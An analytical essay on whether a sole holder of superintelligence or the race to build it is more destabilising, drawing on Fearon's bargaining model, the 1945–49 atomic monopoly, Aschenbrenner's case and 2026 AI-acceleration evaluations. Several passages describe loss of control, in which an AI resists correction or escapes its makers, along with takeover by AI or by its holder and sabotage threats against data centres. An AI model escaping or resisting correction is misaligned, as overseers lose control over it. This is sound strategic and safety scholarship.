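# Would a single holder of superintelligence be destabilising, or is the race to build it the main danger?

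## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, and Segal cautions that it "is not a given" in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Much of the writing on strategy is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a weaker form of AI that would match capable humans at most cognitive tasks. The leading developers are private companies, most of them American. Segal estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

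People who study war and security have two worries about superintelligence, and they often express them together. The monopoly claim is that if a single state or company had superintelligence, the balance of power would shift so far that rivals might go to war to prevent it. The race claim is that most of the danger comes from the competition to build it, because competitors cut safety work and provoke each other. These claims lead to nearly opposite practical advice. A government persuaded by the monopoly claim should fear any developer who pulls far ahead, however careful that developer is, while one persuaded by the race claim should fear a close contest most and might be relieved by a large lead.

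### How their authors state them

The best-known version of the monopoly claim comes from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they published a long paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, and a short version in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They suppose that Chinese laboratories overtake American ones and come close to building a superintelligence that improves itself. The United States would then be in mortal danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, because an uncontrolled one would threaten everybody and a controlled one would threaten the survival of every other state. Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. If the United States were ahead instead, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by" either.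 They therefore propose deterring any bid for monopoly by threatening sabotage.

The claim that a single holder would be destabilising is an inference from what states want, supported by an analogy with the early nuclear age. It predicts how rivals would behave, so evidence of their actual behaviour can count for or against it. The three authors also accept part of the race claim, since they warn that a state rushing for superiority might accidentally lose control of its AI.

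The fullest short debate on the race claim is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research institute RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The editors open with a dispute they label "capability versus ambiguity", over whether the greater risk comes from the power of a mature AGI or from the uncertain period of its development.

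Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the problem is the unbridled pace of AI development. Developers cut corners because AI is hard to make safe and secure and being first brings large rewards. The potential harm from cutting corners grows as the systems become more capable and as armies and intelligence agencies start to depend on them. He expects four kinds of crisis: a "flash war" that automated systems escalate before people can step in, a war that one state launches to stop another's AI, a catastrophic AI-assisted biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over an advanced system.

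Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disagrees about speed. She argues that states blunder into war because they misjudge each other, and that misjudgment is most likely during a long "pre-AGI zone" in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. Moving through that zone faster would leave less time for mistakes, provided that governments and firms could watch one another's progress. She also expects AGI to help afterwards by letting leaders simulate a crisis and see how the other side would read a given move.

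The editors think the answer will depend on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure, and on whether the same pressure makes openness less likely. Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that moving faster could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, that period is already very short, so hurrying would achieve much less.

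The two claims also overlap. Brundage fears a war in which a state attacks to stop a rival's AI, and supporters of the monopoly claim predict the same war. If it happened, both camps could say they had been right. Two hypothetical questions help separate the claims. The first is whether the danger would remain if the leading developer had no close competitor to hurry it. The second is whether it would remain if several developers moved slowly and none came near a monopoly.

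### Power, control and war

A sole holder is the one state, company or group that controls superintelligence while no one else has it. To be dominant, it also needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together (some papers write "decisive military advantage"). The distinction matters because several states have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. According to the editors' summary in the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not remove this protection, so even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If the same held for superintelligence, a sole holder might be immensely rich and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

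The holder could be a company as well as a government. Segal warns that the leading AI companies, if they reached superintelligence, could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. "Destabilising" therefore has to cover raising the chance either that states attack one another or that somebody overturns a political order by force. The RAND editors generally use the word only for conflict between states, which excludes a coup by a company.

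A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears that another will finish first. Firms can also compete for years on price or reliability without that fear. OpenAI relies on a similar distinction in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it favours a competitive market in which many companies succeed and rejects a race with a sole winner.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct. Racing may make this more likely, but the risk exists without a race. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* summarises the view of the theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that a powerful enough system would lead to doom. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes developers who are not racing.

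The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, turns a race into a threat of war. One state takes a step for its own safety. Its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and responds in kind, which leaves the first state less safe. After a few rounds, each side starts to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. A preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be much weaker later, can then look rational to a government that never wanted a war. (Brundage calls this "preemptive war", a term scholars usually keep for a strike against an attack already on its way.) Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as early nuclear examples. She thinks AI is harder to assess than missiles were, because an observer can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private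 computing clusters, and commercial developers follow their own timetables.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". This process of AI improving AI is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government guide of November 2026, uses that term only when no human intervention is needed.

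One round of AI improving AI does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Each generation has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and experiments need chips and electricity as well as ideas. To use invented numbers, if AI doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed constant, three years would bring as much progress as six years at the old pace. If the speed kept doubling every year, to two, four and then eight times the old pace, the same three years would bring fourteen years' worth.

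The size of that effect matters to both claims. A developer who was a few months ahead when the loop closed could soon be too far ahead to catch, which would give rivals a reason to panic over a small lead. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure what a system can do and build safeguards for it, which is the most extreme form of Brundage's worry.

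### Three periods

People who call superintelligence destabilising may have any of three stretches of time in mind, and the dangers differ between them.

The contest is the first stage, when nobody has superintelligence or seems close to getting it. This stage includes cut corners, theft of models and mutual suspicion, and most of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage is about it.

The approach is the weeks or months when one side seems about to succeed, whether or not it is. The RAND editors credit Karl Mueller, another contributor, with the point that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever its real state, so a government might attack a project that was years from success or was never going to work. The Time article is about this period, since it describes rivals reacting when a monopoly is "imminent". The blogger thezvi also places the threat in this period,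 arguing in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the imminent arrival of superintelligence endangers the power of everyone who is not developing it, even if one sets aside any risk to humanity as a whole.

Possession begins once one side has superintelligence. If its lead is decisive, rivals may no longer have any hope of winning a war, and some argue that a sole holder could bring peace. The remaining danger is what the holder might do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge from takeover by the AI.

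A monopoly could therefore be dangerous to pursue but stable once achieved. The standard description of that stable state comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine or a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. All of these could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among those problems, so a singleton could end the race without one country having won it.

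Bostrom also describes how a singleton could form by conquest. An agency with a "decisive lead" in AI could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. He writes of a decisive technological advantage, which is close to what later writers call a decisive strategic advantage. Once formed, a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. He warns that creating a singleton by force is risky where opponents still have significant power, and that trying to prevent one can also be risky.

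A stable order can still be a terrible one. When a single state goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Bostrom observes that all of these corrections disappear under a bad singleton. For a similar reason, Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* prefers a plural world with many powerful AIs, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single trustworthy holder. Naam's evidence is the record of past societies, so it is weakest on his opponents' concern that this technology may be too dangerous to spread widely. Neither argument is about war, and a war scare during the race to build superintelligence would not be evidence of how the winner would rule. Nor would peace after someone had won show that the race had been safe.

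### Where AI stands in late 2026

The race to build superintelligence is under way, and some of the people in it think they are close. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote late in the year that "superintelligence is arriving". He was apparently responding to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model.

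Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

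The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

People still direct the research. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's work but found it hard to say by how much. According to his summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. The AI Security Institute likewise found that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it saw reasons why progress could slow down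 as well as speed up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the research literature, found systems that retained useful changes and, in limited settings, got better at producing further ones, but it found no reliably accelerating self-improvement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, is more alarmed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, and that if the acceleration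 compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, which is a reason to take her seriously, but a single measured doubling cannot show that another will follow.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell its shares to the public. The redactions matter to the argument between Kreps and Brundage because Kreps's case for speed assumes that rivals can see enough to keep their expectations in line. Because of competition, the report gives the headline number without the explanation, so a foreign government reading it would learn that Anthropic had sped up but would have little evidence about whether the speed-up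 was likely to continue.

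## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Those four years, when one country alone held a new kind of weapon, are the closest historical parallel to a single holder of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw on the early nuclear age for their monopoly claim, and some Americans who want their country to be the first to reach superintelligence call for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the bomb. The period is also evidence about racing, because one race led up to the monopoly and another began during it.

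### The race against Germany

The German army started a uranium research programme in 1939. The historian David Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects. But in 1942 Germany decided against a serious effort, and the army gave up control of the research. Germany's last large reactor experiment, at Haigerloch in early 1945, never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Britain put its own work aside in 1943 to join the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, and by August 1945 the United States had two bombs ready for use.

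For about three years, the Allies were racing a competitor that had mostly stopped. This supports one part of the race claim, that fear of a rival can determine how fast a country works, whatever the rival is doing. The project also outlasted its original purpose. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August President Truman used the bombs against Japan. Holloway thinks that Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender, but that he also believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin.

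Under the monopoly claim, trouble should come just before a monopoly, while a rival can still prevent it, but none came in 1945. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, yet the Soviet bomb effort stayed small until the war was nearly over, and he did not try to stop the American one. This is weak evidence against the claim, because he was America's ally in a war for survival and had no practical way to attack laboratories in New Mexico.

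Stalin regarded the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, intended to deny it gains in the Far East and give Washington the upper hand in the peace settlement. Within two weeks, the American monopoly had set off a second race, as Stalin signed a decree putting his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

### A small and secret arsenal

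The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The energy secretary released official figures only in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Department of Energy (1993) counted 2 bombs in 1945 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers throughout. The reason for the difference is unclear, but both series show a small stock until 1947 and rapid growth from 1948.

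| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had the components of about seven bombs but no complete weapon.

Very few people knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, complained in a 1949 speech that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). If a leading senator could not tell whether his own country was strong or weak in atomic weapons, a foreign government could misjudge its strength even more easily. Kreps's argument that states blunder into war by misjudging each other therefore applies to the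 early bomb as well as to AI.

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. Gian Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes Pincher, their first plan for fighting the Soviet Union, in which bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India would destroy Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. In 1949 the Harmon report estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would do little to weaken the public's will to fight and might strengthen it. That December the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a plan that assumed Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe anyway, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944 and 1945.

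### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, made a conditional offer to end the monopoly. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would have the right to inspect. No great power could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

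The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days by proposing the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and controls would come afterwards. Moscow also refused to give up the veto. The negotiations failed, and Holloway notes that national governments, rather than international organisations, then determined the future of atomic energy.

The order of the steps mattered because neither side could make the other complete the later ones. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and admitted inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Even if the Americans then scrapped their bombs as promised, they would still have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have scrapped its main counterweight to the Soviet army in exchange for inspections that might never come.

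American officials had the same worry four years later. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy review from April 1950, warned that an agreement on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union. Moscow might sign it and then invade Western Europe with conventional forces, leaving the Americans "in a race to redevelop atomic weapons" during a war. *NSC 68* therefore favoured settling conventional forces at the same time. It also argued that effective atomic control would require the Soviet Union to open up so much that its political system would begin to change.

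### Berlin and the end of the monopoly

The monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet conduct. American diplomats had hoped that the bomb would make Moscow more pliable, but Stalin adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that showing weakness would invite further pressure. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June, Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay inside the Soviet occupation zone, and the Western powers began supplying those sectors by air.

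Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but the air force had not modified these aircraft to carry atomic weapons. Holloway calls the deployment the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years. The blockade nevertheless continued for another ten months, and the airlift probably did more than the bombers to end it.

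Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. It also gave the Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. The bomb made relations more tense, though few people on either side expected a world war soon. This gives some support to the claim that a monopoly is destabilising, but a war scare caused by the bomb would have been much stronger evidence.

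The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months behind the target its government had set in 1946 but several years ahead of the date the CIA had thought probable. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped by giving Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet device closely copied. But the Soviet Union also needed plutonium, and it had enough for a second bomb only in November and for a third only at the end of December.

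The first Soviet atomic test hardly changed the military balance at first, but the United States responded immediately. Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb, and *NSC 68* called for a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had matched it by 1955. Stalin agreed to support a North Korean invasion five months after his first atomic test, but Holloway doubts that the loss of the American monopoly led to the Korean War. He thinks the Communist victory in China mattered more, since Stalin knew how few bombs he had.

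### How an expected loss of power can cause war

Americans who could see the monopoly ending had a motive to attack before it did. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of that motive. (Fearon now argues that AGI would leave second-strike forces intact.) Because war destroys lives and wealth, there should be some division of whatever two states are fighting over that both prefer to war, so rational governments need a reason for failing to agree on one. One such reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it and nobody can force that state to keep its word.

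Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today and would lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 50 minus 10, or 40. After a shift in power, its chance of winning will fall to 10 percent, and war will be worth 10 minus 10, or nothing. If the rising state has the same odds today and would also lose 10 by fighting, it too can expect 40 from war. A permanent equal division would give each state 50, so both should prefer it to war.

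But the rising state cannot guarantee the division. Once it is stronger, it can demand everything, and its opponent will give in because fighting would gain it nothing. The rising state can only make concessions in advance. If it can hand over no more than 20 today, the declining state must choose between getting 20 now and nothing later, or going to war and expecting 40. It attacks, although an enforceable agreement would have left both states better off.

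Fearon's general model has the same structure. The disputed good yields a benefit in every period, and the rising state can give up at most the whole of the current period's benefit. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of victory now, and p₂ is its chance after the shift. Both states weight the next period by δ relative to the present one. The declining state's cost of war is c, in units of one period's benefit. Setting δ at 0.8 reproduces the example, because a stake worth 100 in total then yields 20 in the first period. With p₁ at 0.5, p₂ at 0.9 and c at 0.5 (10 divided by 20), the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.02, so there is war.

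The declining state's motive to attack depends on how far its chance of winning would fall and how much war would cost. If its chance fell only from 50 to 35 percent, waiting would be worth exactly as much as attacking. If war cost 35 instead of 10, attacking would bring only 15, so the state would do better to accept its decline and take the 20.

Unlike in the security dilemma, the two governments in this model agree about their relative strength and understand each other's aims perfectly, so better intelligence or friendlier intentions would not solve the problem. The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. Fearon's one remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new power. He interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" as an example of this,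 since a state that gained land sometimes let others gain too.

It is harder to say how often this happens. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's own, more cautious reading of 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, so they were more willing to risk war, but they still hoped that Russia would back down. The fear of decline therefore probably combined with other causes. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism explains preventive war, pre-emptive attacks and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

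### The advocates of preventive war

In the late 1940s the United States held the atomic monopoly but expected its relative power to decline, because every year brought a Soviet bomb closer. Several American officers argued for preventive war, consistent with Fearon's model. In a 1947 government report, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy who builds a force for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first would be defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a largely nuclear preventive war in a secret memorandum the following year.

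The idea also reached the president through official channels. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reported in December 1947 that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider changing national strategy accordingly, and they bracketed the relevant paragraphs for his attention. According to Gentile, they acknowledged that the decision was political but did not try to discredit the proposal.

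Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The two best-known public appeals for it came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from the post. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described preventive war as a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

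In Britain the best-known advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Ray Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) traces how Russell's position changed. In December 1947 he proposed that a Western alliance invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think Moscow would give way, but by May 1948 he was writing privately that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He wanted to use the atomic monopoly, while it lasted, to create a world government with control of atomic energy. In Fearon's terms, that government would be the enforcer without which states cannot rely on each other's promises.

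Scholars still dispute whether this was advocacy of war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* agrees with Perkins that it was a conditional threat intended to prevent war. Douglas Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. He had argued earlier that the condition means little when an ultimatum demands that a state surrender its sovereignty. Russell himself told the BBC in 1959 that the charge was "entirely true", in an exchange reprinted in The Spectator (1996). Lackey has the stronger argument on the practical question, because a government that makes such a threat has to be ready to carry it out.

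*NSC 68* makes the fullest official case against preventive war. It estimates that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. It expects the long war that followed to destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, which the United States was trying to protect. It also argues that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that a victor who had started such a war would struggle to build an international order. It makes an exception if an enemy attack is already on its way or about to begin.

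It is hard to know how much the moral objections would have counted if the military ones had been weaker. The drafters thought the moral considerations were no less important for being hard to measure, and the president clearly shared them. But the United States never had to choose between an easy, certain victory now and an equal rival later, as a sole holder of superintelligence might, because it had few bombs and its allies were exposed. American power was also still growing in absolute terms, with the stockpile more than tripling between 1948 and 1949, so the country's chances of winning a war did not collapse when the monopoly ended.

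### How far the analogy goes

The atomic case is most useful as evidence of how a monopolist behaves while its lead is shrinking. But the claim that a monopoly would be destabilising is mainly about the state that is behind and expects to lose for good. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that the period before one state gets superintelligence carries a significant risk of war. Stalin was in the weaker position in 1945, but he could expect to catch up, so building his own bomb was a sensible response. American bombs could not design better bombs, and a Soviet bomb four years later was still enough to end the monopoly.

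A state that was a few months behind in an intelligence explosion might have no such hope. Its prospects would then fall further, which in Fearon's model gives it a stronger reason to attack early. The leader's advantage could also become useful much faster. By the official count, it took the United States until 1948 to assemble fifty bombs, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips to run it.

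The atomic monopoly is an even weaker guide to loss of control, because bombs can explode by accident but do not choose targets or resist dismantling. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that fears of being overtaken and of war are familiar from earlier arms races, and treat loss of control as the new danger. They argue that a state with decisive superiority could put itself at the top of the international order, but that a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control might take that place instead. Truman could safely leave his bombs in storage, whereas a superintelligence might endanger its holder even if it were never used as a weapon.

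An agreement to share or limit AI may also be harder to verify than Baruch's plan would have been. Rendall and colleagues, like Kreps, think AI is harder to count than missiles, and they add that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors could at least have looked for uranium mines and processing plants. Large data centres are visible too, but inspectors would still have to establish what was running inside them.

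Other differences make superintelligence less dangerous than the analogy suggests. In 1945 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them today, so a war between them could do far more harm than winning it would be worth, and in Fearon's model a state has no motive for preventive attack if the harm from war is great enough. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, although they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

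Theft could also end an AI monopoly sooner. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. A government that stole a finished AI model could run it on chips it already owned. A short monopoly would give rivals less reason to attack, though it would leave the two sides racing again.

Finally, a country can share the benefits of AI without handing over the system, which makes Fearon's remedy of giving away some power more practical than it was with bombs. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments. That would address the problem that caused Baruch's and Gromyko's proposals to fail, but only if both sides trusted the AI before one of them was too far ahead to need an agreement.

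## The American argument for getting there first

Some of the people most worried about a race to superintelligence want the United States to move faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of their case in June 2024 as "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He agrees with Brundage that a close race is extremely dangerous, because neither side would dare to slow down. He argues that the United States should therefore get so far ahead that the race is no longer close.

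### Aschenbrenner's case

The argument begins with military power. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He thinks billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have at least the coalition's advantage. In a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough, because the leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down an enemy's forces even before building many new weapons of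 its own.

The comparison with Iraq leaves out production. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a superintelligence's designs would still have to be turned into equipment that an army could use. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who think that procurement and production would slow everything down. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories too. He may be right, but robotics would then have to advance almost as fast as software. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that winning the AI race guarantees no military or economic benefit unless the winner knows how to turn better AI into something useful. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and his claim of complete dominance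 over a nuclear power depends on this.

He then argues that the United States cannot escape the contest by holding back, because China could build superintelligence too. In 2024 he thought Chinese models were at best as good as second-tier American ones, but that China could catch up by building more data centres and stealing American methods. Chinese factories could already make chips on the process that Nvidia had used for its A100. These chips offered perhaps a half or a third as much performance for the money, but chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to become a tighter limit than chips, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

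Aschenbrenner thinks an authoritarian winner would be the worst outcome. Dictators have always had to fear coups and popular revolts. Robotic soldiers and police who always obeyed, together with mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection, could remove that fear and make a dictatorship permanent. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right, and wants a society that can correct its mistakes. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist, but he hopes the constitutional system left by America's founders would hold.

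The last part of the case is the claim that a large lead is stabilising. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader may have to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give a large share of its computing power to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. If the leader were two months ahead and its rival kept going, a six-month pause would leave it four months behind. If it were two years ahead, it could take the same pause and still lead by eighteen months. (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of the race in 2016 that also relates a team's lead to its caution.)

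In Aschenbrenner's plan, Washington would offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He does not expect a treaty before then. He argues that the nuclear reductions of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat could gain little by building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because a country that secretly built a few could dominate the rest. He thinks an agreement to hold back AI would be unstable in the same way, since a few months of secret work might be decisive.

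### From an essay to official policy

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top one of its 32 recommendations was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to most definitions of superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that the commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. If that were also true of AI, the programme would have started in the close race that Aschenbrenner most wanted to avoid.

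Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a multinational version the month before in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the hoped-for result as perhaps the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei calls this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American national security, whatever one thinks of its politics. Amodei later wrote, in a January 2026 essay, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder.

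The Trump administration talks about winning in simpler terms. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president, collects several official statements. The White House published an AI Action Plan with over 90 measures in July 2025, and its coordinator, David Sacks, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. That November, Executive Order 14363 described a race for global technological dominance and likened the task to the Manhattan Project. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should, and he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "Whoever wins AI wins." A day later he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

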